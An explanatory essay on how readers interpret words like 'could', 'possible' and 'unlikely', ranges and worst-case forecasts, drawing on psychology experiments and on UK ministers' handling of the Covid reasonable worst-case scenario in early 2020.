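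In some forecasts, the low end of the range is the alarming one. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which participants named the highest possible rent for a flat when speaking to an owner thinking of letting it, and the lowest when speaking to someone looking for a home. Their choice depended on what the listener would care about. By the same logic, a mayor who hears that a dam "could fail in five years" has good reason to take five years as the earliest plausible date.

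"Could" can make a central estimate sound like a ceiling, but it can also make a worst case sound probable. Teigen and colleagues found that people use "can" for the rarest outcomes, yet believe that an outcome that "can happen" has a substantial chance of happening. If a planner who sees a 10% chance of the river reaching 6 metres says that it "could reach 6 metres", the listener correctly takes 6 metres as the top of the range but is likely to think the chance is far higher than 10%.

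The weak point in this account is that most of the evidence comes from people completing sentences, which shows what speakers do. The account of the river depends on listeners working backwards from the same habit. That is plausible, but completing a sentence is a different task from reading a newspaper.

### Where people put "possible" and "likely"

In *How Much Will the Sea Level Rise?*, Juanchich and Sirota (2017) showed participants a bar chart of projected sea-level rises for 2100, running from 10 to 18 inches with most projections in the middle. Participants completed a sentence such as "It is possible that the sea will rise ... inches", then estimated the chance that the rise they had named would happen. The first three experiments used 93, 98 and 88 American online workers, and the fourth used 89 psychology students in London.

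The effect for "possible" was weaker than in the lottery. Among the online workers who saw the word alone, 37% named a rise at or above the top of the chart and 10% named one at or below the bottom. Among the students, the figures were 43% and 21%. Only about 30 people saw each version of the sentence, so these percentages are rough. People who worried more about climate change were no more likely to pick the extremes, which suggests that participants weren't choosing high numbers to make a point.

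In 2023, Juanchich and two colleagues found an even smaller extremity effect when they let people choose their own likelihood word, which earlier studies had always supplied. They showed 114 British adults test results for an invented brand and asked them to complete the sentence "It is ... that the battery in a Comfor computer will last for ... hours". Only 15% named an extreme duration. Most named the most common result and called it "likely", "expected", "probable" or a similar word, and hardly anyone wrote "possible". The researchers excluded about a quarter of the answers because they made no sense, but the pattern appeared again when 121 Americans picked words and durations from a list.

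| Wording | Where people put the outcome | Share of cases with that outcome | Chance people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" (sea level) | 77% at or above the top, 13% at or below the bottom | 5% | 25% |
| "Possible" (sea level) | 37% at or above the top, 10% at or below the bottom | 25% | 58% |
| "Virtually certain" (sea level) | none at the top, 20% at or below the bottom | 32% | 67% |
| Own choice of word (batteries) | 15% at either extreme | 30% | 64% |

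The extremity effect comes from particular words, and its explanatory power is limited because people seldom use those words when they only want to describe what to expect. Readers are much less likely to take "most likely 4 metres" for an extreme than "could reach 4 metres". But scientists and journalists often use the words that produce the effect. In one IPCC report, Juanchich and Sirota counted 355 uses of "possible", which isn't on the IPCC's list, and 80 of "unlikely", which is.

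In another of the 2023 experiments, 91 people read a claim that a battery was likely to last 2.5 hours and chose what they thought the speaker meant. Of these, 70% chose "about 2.5 hours", 21% "at least" and 9% "at most". For a similar claim about how much a pair of jeans would shrink, 84% chose "about". This is the closest any of these studies came to testing where people place a stated central value. However, the participants could see from the chart that 2.5 hours was the most common result, and newspaper readers usually don't have a chart to check.

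People seem to use "likely" to mean "typical", with little regard for the actual probability. In a study of road-building costs that Teigen describes in his talk, 79% of participants called a cost between 100 and 110 million dollars likely, although the chart they saw gave that range only a 16% chance. Few used the word for the highest costs on the chart, which together also had a 16% chance.

When the most common value in a chart (the mode) differs from the median, most people predict the mode. Juanchich and colleagues showed 84 people lopsided results of this kind. For batteries, 70% predicted the mode and 16% the median. For jeans, 63% predicted the mode and 12% the median. A reader who does the same with a forecast will take "the likely date" to mean the mode, even if the forecaster has given her median.

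They also overestimate the probability of that peak, as the last column of the table shows. In a version with 225 people, those who had picked only the most common interval could say almost exactly how many of the tested batteries had fallen in it. But when asked for the probability that a battery would last that long, the same people gave answers that were 38 percentage points too high. Reading the claim as "at least 2.5 hours" would justify a higher probability, but people who read it that way gave about the same answers as everyone else. If readers interpret claims about dams the same way, an engineer who says that a dam will "most likely" fail in its third year, meaning a 14% chance, will leave them thinking the chance is more than 50%.

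Editors still have a reason to prefer the top figure. When 93 people ranked statements about the same battery, they found "up to 3.5 hours" more interesting than "2.5 hours on average", although they tended to rate the average as more useful to a buyer. A preference for the more interesting figure would be enough to turn "60 to 70%" into "up to 70%" in a headline, even if nobody meant to mislead.

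### Worse outcomes and "unlikely" ones

How people read a likelihood word also depends on the event it describes. In experiments published in 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people attached a higher probability to the same phrase when the event was more severe. This severity effect should especially inflate readers' estimates of worst cases, which usually pair a terrible event with a phrase meant to convey a small chance. But readers also know that terrible events tend to be rare, so a "chance" of an earthquake may sound smaller than a "chance" of rain. Studies that compare different kinds of event can therefore hide the severity effect.

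One explanation is politeness. Doctors may say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and Teigen notes that patients often see through this. A patient who expects bad news to be softened will assume a higher probability than the doctor's words suggest. But people who issue public warnings have an incentive to use strong words so that others act, and an audience that expects this will assume a lower probability. In 2003 Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag found that speakers and listeners understood probability words differently, depending on how severe the event was. They suspected that the public might therefore underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports.

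These two accounts make opposite predictions about a dramatic forecast, but both could be right about different speakers. People may assume the risk is higher than a doctor tells them, but lower than claimed by what they take to be a campaign. Some of the apparent severity effect may also come from which outcomes people pay attention to. Filkukova and Teigen's *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* reports five experiments in which people estimated how often the effects of products such as cosmetics and drugs occur. They judged side effects that "can" happen to be more frequent than the intended benefits.

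A planner who wants to stress that her worst case is improbable will probably call it "unlikely", but readers may take that word to describe outcomes that no model projects. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents looked at a chart of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise, then completed a sentence about what was "unlikely" or what there was "a small possibility" of. They gave the two phrases similar probabilities, 24% and 19% on average. Yet 60% of those given "unlikely" named a rise that none of the models had produced, against 11% of those given "a small possibility". Most participants understood the chart, and those who did were just as likely to name a rise outside the models' projections.

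The same people imagined a scientist on a television panel describing a certain rise in temperature. When she called it "unlikely", 48% thought she was disagreeing with the other scientists, compared with 22% when she said there was "a small possibility" of it. "Unlikely" makes people think of reasons why something won't happen. People also use it to contradict someone who has overstated a danger, so an official who applies it to her own planning scenario may seem to be distancing herself from it.

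The choice of phrase didn't affect how concerned 802 UK residents were when they read a projection of 3°C of warming that the researchers attributed to the IPCC. In a further experiment with 873 people, the phrase had less effect on how much they thought scientists agreed when the projected change was bigger than they had expected. Dramatic forecasts also exceed what their readers expect, so the choice of phrase may have less effect on how people read them.

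### Ranges with a middle

A forecaster can avoid some of these traps by giving numbers for both ends of the range. The evidence suggests that many readers then settle on the midpoint. In a survey of shoppers by Viscusi and colleagues, 65 read that one study had found 150 cases of nerve disease per million and another had found 200. Their median answer was 175.

The midpoint of a range is a good guide to the central estimate when the forecast is symmetrical, but not when it is lopsided. Suppose the engineer in the first section publishes only her 10th and 90th percentiles for how long the dam will last, 1.8 and 13.9 years. A reader who takes the midpoint will think she expects it to last about 7.9 years. Her median is five years, and she thinks there is a 71% chance that the dam will fail within 7.9 years.

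More of the shoppers gave one study's figure, rather than a number between the two, when they knew which study was newer. When the study that found 240 cases had come after the one that found 110, 23 of 94 people answered 240. When the lower figure was the newer one, 18 of 74 answered 110. They may have thought that the later study had replaced the earlier one. The top of the range mattered too. Viscusi and colleagues told people that studies of a fatal cancer had found an average of 130 cases per million, with a high of either 155 or 135. People judged the risk to be greater when the high was 155, although the average was the same. But the shoppers answered by choosing between places to live, so their answers may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as a belief about the risk.

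Johnson and Slovic (1994), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, tested a central estimate with lower and upper bounds. They wrote mock newspaper stories about butydin, an invented chemical that had spread from a waste site into drinking water and might cause cancer. In some stories the US Environmental Protection Agency gave a single figure for the extra risk, either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Other stories added that the true risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten times the estimate. The readers were 180 people who had answered an advertisement in a university newspaper.

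Among readers whose story gave a single figure, 48% said that it gave a range, so Johnson and Slovic limited the main comparison to the 92 people who had identified their own story correctly. In that group, 34% of those who read a range rated the risk as high, compared with 14% of those who read a single figure, and more of them were worried (73% compared with 58%). These 92 are a self-selected half of the sample, so part of the gap could come from who they were. An earlier experiment with 272 readers, in which the stories mentioned only how much lower the true risk might be, found no clear effect on worry. This fits the idea that the upper bound causes the alarm, although those readers were even more confused about whether they had seen a range.

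Two focus groups, with 13 people in all, give some idea of how readers come to focus on the top of a range. They read a story that put a risk between zero and 1 in 100 and called 1 in 1,000 the most likely estimate. Many of them dwelt on the 1 in 100 despite the "most likely" label. One ignored the zero because the agency "wouldn't have reported it" if there were no risk, and "immediately went to worst case scenario". Another predicted that people who didn't want to worry would find plenty of support in the zero.

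Giving a range had mixed effects on people's trust in the agency. Of the 56 people in the main experiment who had noticed a range, 66% agreed that it made the agency seem more honest, but 34% agreed that it made the agency seem less competent. One member of a focus group called the agency's staff "honest imbeciles". Another thought that either residents should sell up and move or the officials should all be fired for "being alarmists". An upper bound provoked this second remark, which is close to the reaction that forecasters fear.

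People can have more than one of these responses at once, because worry, honesty and competence are separate judgments. Someone can dwell on the 1 in 100 and also think less of an agency that can't narrow down the risk. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues found a similar penalty in climate forecasts. A wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain the true value, so a forecaster can state it with more confidence, but ordinary readers tend to associate wide intervals with uncertainty. A scientist who widens her range to be safe may therefore sound less sure of her whole range, including her central estimate.

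In three studies published in 2015, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues asked people which values in a range they thought most likely. Some people pictured something like a bell curve, with the middle most probable, but many did not. People who were better with numbers were more likely to picture a bell curve, as were people given a best estimate along with the range. This supports publishing a central estimate along with the two ends of a range.

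Readers who think every value in a range is equally likely will overestimate the probability of its extremes. If a forecast is symmetrical and bell-shaped, and its published range has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, the highest tenth of that range has a probability of about 4%. Someone who thinks all values in it are equally likely will put that probability at about 9 or 10%, and so will think a near-worst case is more than twice as likely as the forecaster does. This error doesn't make the central estimate look like an upper limit, so it leads people to mistake a worst case for an expected outcome more often than the reverse.

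### Readers facing a drastic forecast

*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* reports a field experiment with policymakers and negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate summit. Participants estimated how much the world would warm by 2100, saw a summary of climate models' forecasts in one of three formats, and then estimated again. They gave the models less weight than their own earlier opinions, but they changed their estimates more when the summary showed each model's forecast as well as the overall range.

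The researchers repeated key parts of the experiment in Rotterdam with 113 business students who had spent months preparing to play delegates in a mock summit. The students started from opinions similar to the negotiators' but ended up closer to the models, and the format made no difference for them. So a finding about format in one group may not hold in another, even a well-informed one. The students may have been readier to change their opinions because they had no real country to represent, but the negotiators may also have had more confidence in opinions formed over years of work.

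The negotiators' caution is similar to how people usually treat advice, which they give a weight of 0.3 to 0.4. It doesn't show that they misread anything, because they reported their own beliefs about warming. Someone who mistook the middle of the models' range for a worst case could give the same answer as someone who understood the range and thought the models were wrong.

None of the experiments described here gave readers a frightening central estimate and asked them where it lay in the forecaster's distribution. The battery and jeans experiments come nearest, but their subjects aren't frightening. Researchers could test this directly by telling one group that scientists' median forecast is for 65% of the population to catch a new virus, telling another group that it is 15%, and asking both what chance the scientists give to a higher figure. The right answer is 50% either way. If the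 first group said 10% and the second said 45%, people would be misreading the estimate because it is drastic. Asking the same people for their own forecasts would show how much they also disbelieved the scientists. Telling half of each group that infections "could reach" the figure would separate the effect of the number from the effect of the verb, which the existing experiments can't do.

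## Experiments on whether people believe frightening forecasts

A reader may understand that 65% is the scientists' median forecast and still think the scientists are wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of disbelief more than misreading, usually by showing people alarming messages about climate change and then asking what they believe. If being dramatic makes a forecast less credible, people should believe a frightening version of a message less than a calm version with the same evidence. Few experiments make that comparison. Many vary how the message ends or how much uncertainty the scientists admit, and they measure anything from belief in global warming to willingness to plant trees.

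### The evidence for backlash

The best-known evidence that dire warnings backfire is a pair of small experiments by Feinberg and Willer. In the first, students read articles about global warming. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) explains that both versions were dire but differed in whether the problem seemed solvable. Among people who believed strongly in a just world, scepticism about climate change fell after the solvable version and rose after the unsolvable one. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of hopelessness than about the effect of drama. An engineer who says that a dam has five years left and that its owner can afford to repair it is sending the kind of message that reduced scepticism.

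The second experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of dramatic messages. Its 45 participants unscrambled sentences and then watched alarming videos. According to Scientific American, those nudged towards believing the world is just were 29% more sceptical than the others. But everyone saw the videos, so the experiment can't show whether the videos made anyone more sceptical.

The experiment was also very small, with about 22 people in each group. Psychologists often measure an effect by d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.8, but messages about climate change usually shift beliefs by 0.1 or less. If the true effect were 0.1, the experiment would produce a statistically significant result about 6% of the time, barely more often than if there were no effect, and any significant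 result would overstate the effect at least sixfold. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 would require nearly 1,600 people per group.

Feinberg and Willer seem to accept the criticism. In 2021, they and two colleagues wrote that the original studies were underpowered and that public opinion had since shifted, and they proposed replications with 6,860 people in total.

Research led by Uri Lifshin, described by PsyPost, provides some further evidence that people resist predictions that threaten them. Lifshin's team studied how people judge scientific articles predicting the end of the world. People who believed in an immortal soul were more willing to accept such a prediction, which Lifshin attributes to their expecting to live on regardless. The first of his studies was correlational, so believers may have differed in other ways, such as already expecting the world to end. But his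 participants judged the forecast itself, whereas Feinberg and Willer measured doubts about climate change in general.

### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

A far larger experiment found no sign that a dire message makes people disbelieve in climate change. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group read a "doom and gloom" text that said climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought and warned of "what terrors are possible, even within the lifetime of a young adult today". A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

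The researchers then measured four outcomes. Participants rated statements such as "Climate change is a global emergency" from 0 to 100, and rated nine climate policies on the same scale. They said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. They could also earn up to eight real trees for a planting charity by doing a tedious number-spotting task.

None of the eleven interventions lowered belief on average. The most effective, which described recent disasters in the participants' own region, raised it by 2.3 points. The doom text raised willingness to share the most, by 12.1 points, and people who doubted climate change also became more willing to share.

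The doom text seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100. People who read it also planted fewer trees, regardless of their initial belief.

Neither result shows that people rejected the message. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that someone who thinks disaster is unstoppable may see no point in planting a tree. Another possible explanation is that people got bored or ran short of time, since the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest. The drop in policy support among doubters is harder to explain without rejection. But the researchers estimated each person's initial belief from answers given afterwards, so the division into doubters and believers depends partly on a statistical model.

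The study didn't measure belief in a just world, so it isn't a direct test of Feinberg and Willer's theory, but its results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that theory. If a third of readers were firm believers in a just world, and the doom text lowered their belief in climate change by 10 points, the average would have fallen by more than 3 points unless the text also made other readers more convinced. With roughly 5,000 people in each group, the study measured average effects on belief to within about 0.7 points either way, so it would have detected a drop of that size.

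In another of the eleven interventions, participants read that if nothing changed, the average temperature "can increase by up to 6.5°C" by 2100, and then wrote themselves a letter from the year 2030. Belief in climate change rose, even among people who had believed little in it at first. The letter may have caused most of the rise. But if drastic figures reliably hardened doubters' views, the exercise should have worked poorly on them. The words "up to" also present 6.5°C as the top of a range, so the result is about a worst case and may not apply to a drastic median.

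*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* comes closer to isolating the effect of dramatic language. Some of its 10,527 participants read that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, while others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis. The basic message did a good deal to correct mistaken ideas about how far scientists agree (d of 0.47) but increased belief in climate change only slightly (0.06 to 0.10). The version with "crisis" worked equally well, so the more alarming word didn't make the scientists less credible or the message more persuasive. Both messages worked better on people who leaned right or had less trust in climate scientists, the opposite of what a backlash would produce.

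Other, less direct evidence points the same way. Sinclair (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, reports that follow-up studies with nationally representative samples, including climate change deniers, replicated the effects of some climate interventions and found no backfire. Those interventions weren't frightening forecasts as such. Rode and Ditto (2021) describe research on emotional climate messages as widespread and disparate, with some studies finding that pessimistic messages motivate people to act.

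The finding that frightening forecasts do not reduce belief is much better supported than Feinberg and Willer's finding that they do. It comes from samples hundreds of times larger, drawn from dozens of countries, and it held when the only change was a more alarming claim. Frightening messages may well reduce policy support among doubters, but that is a different effect, since a person can believe in a danger and still resent being frightened into a carbon tax. All these studies concern climate change, and most people have already heard decades of warnings about it and made up their minds. A forecast about an unfamiliar virus could change people's beliefs more, in either direction.

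### Adding the best and worst cases

The 6.5°C message gave readers only the top of a range. Lauren Howe and four colleagues tested a central estimate in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (2019). They showed a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults a prediction that the sea would rise by about 4 feet over the next century. One group read only that. A second group also read that it could rise by as much as 7 feet, and a third read that it could rise by as little as 1 foot or as much as 7.

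Adding both the best and worst cases to a forecast increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Adding only the worst case had no such effect. Perhaps forecasters who give only the worst case seem to be trying to frighten people, and including the best case makes them seem fair. But readers may simply prefer a complete range to half of one. A group that read only the best case would have helped to separate these explanations. If the reason is suspicion of scaremongering, the best case alone should have raised trust, at least among people inclined to think scientists exaggerate.

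Half the participants also read that storm surges could make the effects of the rise worse "in unpredictable ways". This wiped out the gain in trust and left the share with high trust 4.9 points below the share among people who read only the 4-foot estimate. The pattern was the same across political parties and levels of education. People seem to respect a scientist who can say how wrong she might be, but lose confidence when she adds that some of the damage can't be estimated. This is awkward for an honest forecaster facing a new pandemic, who may have to say both.

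These effects are modest. If the researchers split people evenly, each of the six message combinations had about 200 readers, and chance can easily produce gaps of several points between groups of that size. Everyone also saw the same central estimate of 4 feet, so the experiment shows how to make a given estimate more credible but not whether a median of 10 feet would have been less credible.

### False alarms on icy roads

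A forecaster's record may matter more than the tone of any single message. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to manage a town's roads in winter. Each night, participants saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and advice from a decision aid, then chose whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty if the roads froze. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the study had 354 participants, and LeClerc and Joslyn believed it provided the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. The effect was moderate.

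The task shows why a good warning system produces so many false alarms. Suppose salting costs $1,000 and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night costs $6,000. Salting then pays whenever the chance of a freeze is more than one in six. Over 30 nights with a 20% chance each, salting every night costs $30,000, while never salting costs $36,000 on average. The advice to salt is right on all 30 nights, even though the roads don't freeze on about 24 of them. A manager who judges the advice by whether ice appeared will conclude that the system exaggerates. Ignoring it will save money on most nights but cost more on average over the whole period.

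If the manager is told that each warning means a 20% chance, he should expect about 24 mild nights out of 30, so those nights don't count as failed warnings. According to the headline of an InsuranceNewsNet report, LeClerc and Joslyn's warnings worked best when they included a probability.

Participants in the road-salting experiment got quick feedback on many similar nights, which is ideal for learning how far to trust a source. A government may see one severe pandemic in several decades, and how it judges the last false alarm will depend on memory and politics as well as calculation. The experiment shows that false alarms can reduce compliance, but it gives no reason to expect compliance to fall at the same rate where warnings are rare and the stakes are much higher.

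### When the unlikely happens

Forecasters can also lose credibility by seeming too calm. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people about a volcano whose lava might flow 3.5 kilometres. A volcanologist called this "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both phrases, in either order. Participants rated her knowledge and trustworthiness on five-point scales, learned that the lava had gone that far, and rated her again.

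Her credibility fell in every group. It fell most when she had said only "unlikely" and least when she had said only "20% likelihood", and the choice of wording explained roughly 8% of the variation in how far ratings fell. People who had seen the word first, with the number in brackets, marked her down more than those who had seen the number alone.

A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean about 20% has the same evidence against the volcanologist in all four groups, and should lose the same amount of trust. Jenkins and colleagues think trust fell by different amounts because "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so the event feels like a contradiction when it happens. They note that numbers might instead prompt people to reason more carefully. To separate the two explanations, they propose testing a phrase such as "a chance", which describes a low probability but directs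 attention to the event happening. If the direction of attention explains the difference, this phrase should preserve about as much trust as the number does.

In a second experiment, 243 people read about a flood or a forest fire. Again the expert lost the most credibility by saying "unlikely", while "20%" and "10–30%" did equally well. A third experiment with 246 people found no reliable difference between a single number, a narrow range and a wide one. In an earlier study by other researchers, an analyst who gave a range for the risk of a terrorist attack kept more credibility after a seemingly wrong forecast than one who gave a single percentage. Jenkins and colleagues found no such advantage, but a range didn't hurt the expert's credibility either.

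Participants still responded to the next warning after the expert had lost credibility. When the same volcanologist made the same prediction two years later in the story, they were more inclined to evacuate than before. In the flood and fire experiments, they were willing to pay more for insurance. They had just learned that the disaster could happen, which probably mattered more than their opinion of the expert. The wording of the forecast made no consistent difference to any of these decisions.

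The experiments show that if an official gives the probability of a worst case as a number, people will blame her less if it happens. A dramatic central estimate usually fails because a disaster that seemed likely doesn't happen. In 2017, Jenkins and her colleagues studied a "likely" event that didn't occur, and found that the choice between words and numbers made no difference to the forecaster's credibility.

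## What ministers made of the UK's Covid worst case

Some people in the volcano experiment were told exactly how likely the lava was to travel 3.5 kilometres. British ministers in early 2020 were given a figure for how many people Covid might kill, but only a verbal description of how likely that was. The public inquiry that Boris Johnson set up has published minutes, messages and testimony about how they interpreted it.

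### A scenario borrowed from influenza

The figure came from SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which advises the government in a crisis. SAGE adapted officials' existing reasonable worst-case scenario for pandemic influenza. The philosopher Jonathan Birch pieced together the scenario's assumptions from SAGE's minutes and papers in *Science and policy in extremis* (2021). By his account, the scenario had the virus infecting 80% of the population in about nine weeks and killing 1% of those infected, which comes to 520,000 deaths in a population of about 65 million. A draft of 4 March 2020 also assumed that no vaccine or effective treatment would arrive before or during the epidemic.

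The UK's figure of 80% infected follows from similar assumptions about how easily the virus spreads to the 60 to 70% that Merkel quoted, although it sounds like an extreme version of her range. Her range comes from calculating the share of people who must be immune before the epidemic starts to shrink, which is 58% at the R of 2.4 that SAGE assumed. The total infected ends up higher, because people who are already infected at that point go on infecting others. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes evenly, an epidemic that nobody slows down ends when the share infected, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), which gives 88% for an R of 2.4. Real populations mix unevenly, which lowers the total, so for the share infected, at least, the "worst case" of 80% was close to a central estimate of what would happen if nobody did anything.

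SAGE had told a parliamentary committee in 2010 that a reasonable worst case described "the worst that might realistically happen", and that most pandemics should turn out milder. In July 2009 the government's reasonable worst case for swine flu was 65,000 deaths in the UK, and Deirdre Hine's official review of the response later counted 457. The 65,000 was not a prediction, so the low toll didn't prove the planners wrong, but it was easy to remember the episode as a false alarm.

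### One figure, five weeks

On 29 January 2020 Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told COBR, the government's emergency committee, that the UK was basing its plans on the reasonable worst case. He said the outbreak might stay in China or become a pandemic that reached the UK, and he called the second outcome plausible but perhaps weeks or months away. When Boris Johnson, the former prime minister, testified to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) in December 2023, its lead counsel, Hugo Keith, took him through the minutes and said the scenario in circulation at the time of the meeting implied 800,000 deaths. Johnson said he hadn't seen that figure.

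Two days after the COBR meeting, the Cabinet heard that each infected person was infecting two and a half to three others and that about 2% were dying. Ministers could have roughly calculated from this that if 60% of 65 million people caught the virus and 2% of them died, the toll would be 780,000. Keith thought it unclear whether the 2% referred only to confirmed cases, which would make that figure too high, but it shows the scale. Ministers instead mainly discussed evacuating British citizens and the danger to developing countries.

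Whitty briefed Johnson on 4 February. According to Chris Wormald, then the health department's most senior official, and notes by Johnson's private secretary, Imran Shafi, the prime minister was sceptical about the possible number of deaths. He pointed out that people had also given high figures for swine flu and BSE, the cattle disease that can kill people who eat infected beef. Johnson told the Inquiry he didn't remember saying this, but agreed he had wanted to probe the forecasts.

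On 6 February Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, told colleagues that the government's chief scientist, Patrick Vallance, thought the virus was probably out of control and would sweep the world. On 26 February the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told COBR, the government's emergency committee, that the worst-case assumptions "looked close to becoming the reasonable planning assumptions", and cited the cases in Italy. Johnson wasn't at the meeting. He first testified that nobody had told him about the remark, then that he didn't remember it.

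On 28 February Johnson met officials to discuss a paper by Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government's crisis-management unit. She wrote that in a reasonable worst case about half the population would become ill and up to 520,000 people could die. She added that the numbers were for planning and "not a prediction". Johnson recalled that she also wrote that the outbreak might resemble a bad flu pandemic or be milder. He remembered asking his officials whether he should expect a flu pandemic or 520,000 deaths. According to Shafi's notes, Johnson asked what the strategy was and when the big decisions would come, and said that overreaction did the most damage.

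On 3 March Cummings complained to a colleague that Johnson "thinks it'll be like swine flu". Nearly four years later, Johnson gave a similar account, saying that he and his colleagues could see the arithmetic but "didn't think that the RWCS [reasonable worst-case scenario] was very likely to happen". He called their reasoning from earlier worst cases "fallacious inductive logic", and said that this time predictions close to the worst had turned out to be correct.

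### Did ministers misread it?

Hammond called the figure a worst case and said it wasn't a prediction. Johnson correctly took this to mean that the scenario could happen but probably wouldn't, which is how SAGE had described such scenarios to Parliament. Nobody had given him a median, so he couldn't have made the same mistake as the mayor in the earlier sections, who took the engineer's median for a worst case.

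The label hadn't changed since January, although some of the people using it had begun to expect something close to the scenario it described. Keith asked whether anyone at the meeting had challenged Hammond about this, since COBR had heard two days earlier that the worst case was close to coming true. Johnson called it a very good question and said he couldn't answer it. Officials had commissioned the paper before the COBR meeting, so outdated wording may be part of the explanation.

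Even an up-to-date paper would have had a problem, because "reasonable worst case" covers a very wide range of probabilities. Bradley and Roussos, in *Following the Science*, point out that the UK's National Risk Register requires such a scenario to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance. The register sets no maximum. Suppose an adviser thought in January that there was a 5% chance of something like 520,000 deaths without strong action, and by the end of February thought the chance was 60%. She could have described this to the prime minister as the reasonable worst case both times, and he would have had no way of knowing that her estimate had changed.

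Nobody seems to have written down how likely advisers thought the scenario was, so it is hard to say how far the "worst case" label lagged behind their beliefs. Vallance's view reached Johnson second-hand in a text message. Hancock was a minister describing planning assumptions, which aren't forecasts, and Keith's description of the scenario as "coming to pass" goes a little further than the minutes. Johnson also argued, fairly, that the scientists hadn't told him the virus called for urgent action in early February, and that they and he had expected the first wave to peak in May or June.

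A better label might not have been enough, because there is good evidence that Johnson also disbelieved the numbers. On 31 January the Cabinet heard infection and death rates without any worst-case label, and these didn't prompt ministers to act. Johnson said that if they had stopped to think about the mathematical implications of the forecasts, "and we'd believed them", they might have acted differently. He also remembered seeing a note that put the death rate in Italy at 8%. That figure described patients who had already fallen ill, not a scenario, but his instinct was that it couldn't be right.

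Johnson had some reason to be sceptical in January. SARS and MERS, two earlier coronaviruses, killed a larger share of their known cases than Covid did, yet neither spread widely in the UK. Those precedents were evidence that a dangerous virus may be contained, but they didn't show what happens once containment fails, and by late February Covid was spreading in Italy. BSE and swine flu were weaker precedents because, as Keith put it, neither had a 2% fatality rate. Johnson also mistook the earlier worst cases for forecasts that had failed, as the mayor does when three dams outlast the engineer's pessimistic dates.

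Johnson's testimony calls for some caution. He was explaining a failure for which critics blamed him, and saying that all of Whitehall shared a mindset spreads the blame widely. But the private notes of 4 February and Cummings's message of 3 March support his main point, and neither was written to help him at a public inquiry. The best reading is that ministers understood the label, that it was out of date by late February, and that they were inclined to doubt the numbers anyway. The record can't show how much the outdated label and the ministers' doubts each contributed.

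### Nearly the same number in Report 9

On 16 March Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published what became known as Report 9. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if there were no control measures and people did not spontaneously change their behaviour, a condition the team called unlikely. The figure was almost identical to the worst case that Johnson had read about on 28 February.

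Report 9 made clear that the number depended little on luck and was roughly what would follow from doing nothing. Calling it a worst case had suggested that the country would have to be unlucky to reach it. Within a week of the report, the government had closed schools and imposed a national lockdown. Ministers may have acted because the same number had finally been described properly, but the timing alone doesn't show this.

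The timing can't prove that, because too much else changed in the same few days. The Inquiry found that it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than officials had thought. Report 9 also projected that, even with moderate measures, demand for critical care would be at least eight times capacity. Birch finds neither the numbers nor the shortage of beds a convincing explanation, because SAGE had been writing since 26 February that demand was likely to outstrip supply in the worst case. He thinks the important change was that Ferguson's team modelled a new option, closing schools for about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. As far as he could find, SAGE had never treated that as a realistic possibility. On his account, ministers and advisers were slow to act partly because they didn't think anything they could do would work.

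Johnson's testimony partly fits this. He said that by the end of February, with border controls ruled out and contact tracing weaker than he had hoped, he struggled to see what the government should do. People may be quicker to call a forecast unlikely when they can't think of a response, much as readers in Feinberg and Willer's study were more sceptical of warnings that offered no remedy.

Report 9's projection of 510,000 UK deaths was also easy to mistake for a failed prediction, because the official toll was 41,650 by 1 September 2020. But the projection was for an uncontrolled epidemic, and by then the country had locked down and people had changed their behaviour. The gap between the two figures is therefore very weak evidence about whether Ferguson's team was right.

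### Planning around a single bad outcome

While ministers thought the scenario too unlikely to act on, SAGE was relying on its assumptions to choose a strategy. Birch considers this the group's main mistake in early 2020.

The scenario assumed no vaccine, no effective treatment and no working system of contact tracing. SAGE also assumed that the country could keep up restrictions for at most 13 to 17 weeks, and that only half of households would comply with quarantine. On those assumptions, suppressing the virus completely in the spring would only postpone the epidemic to the autumn and winter, when hospitals are busiest. Letting a slower wave pass through the population by summer would be better. From 5 March until 16 March, SAGE therefore favoured a limited set of measures over the strongest ones.

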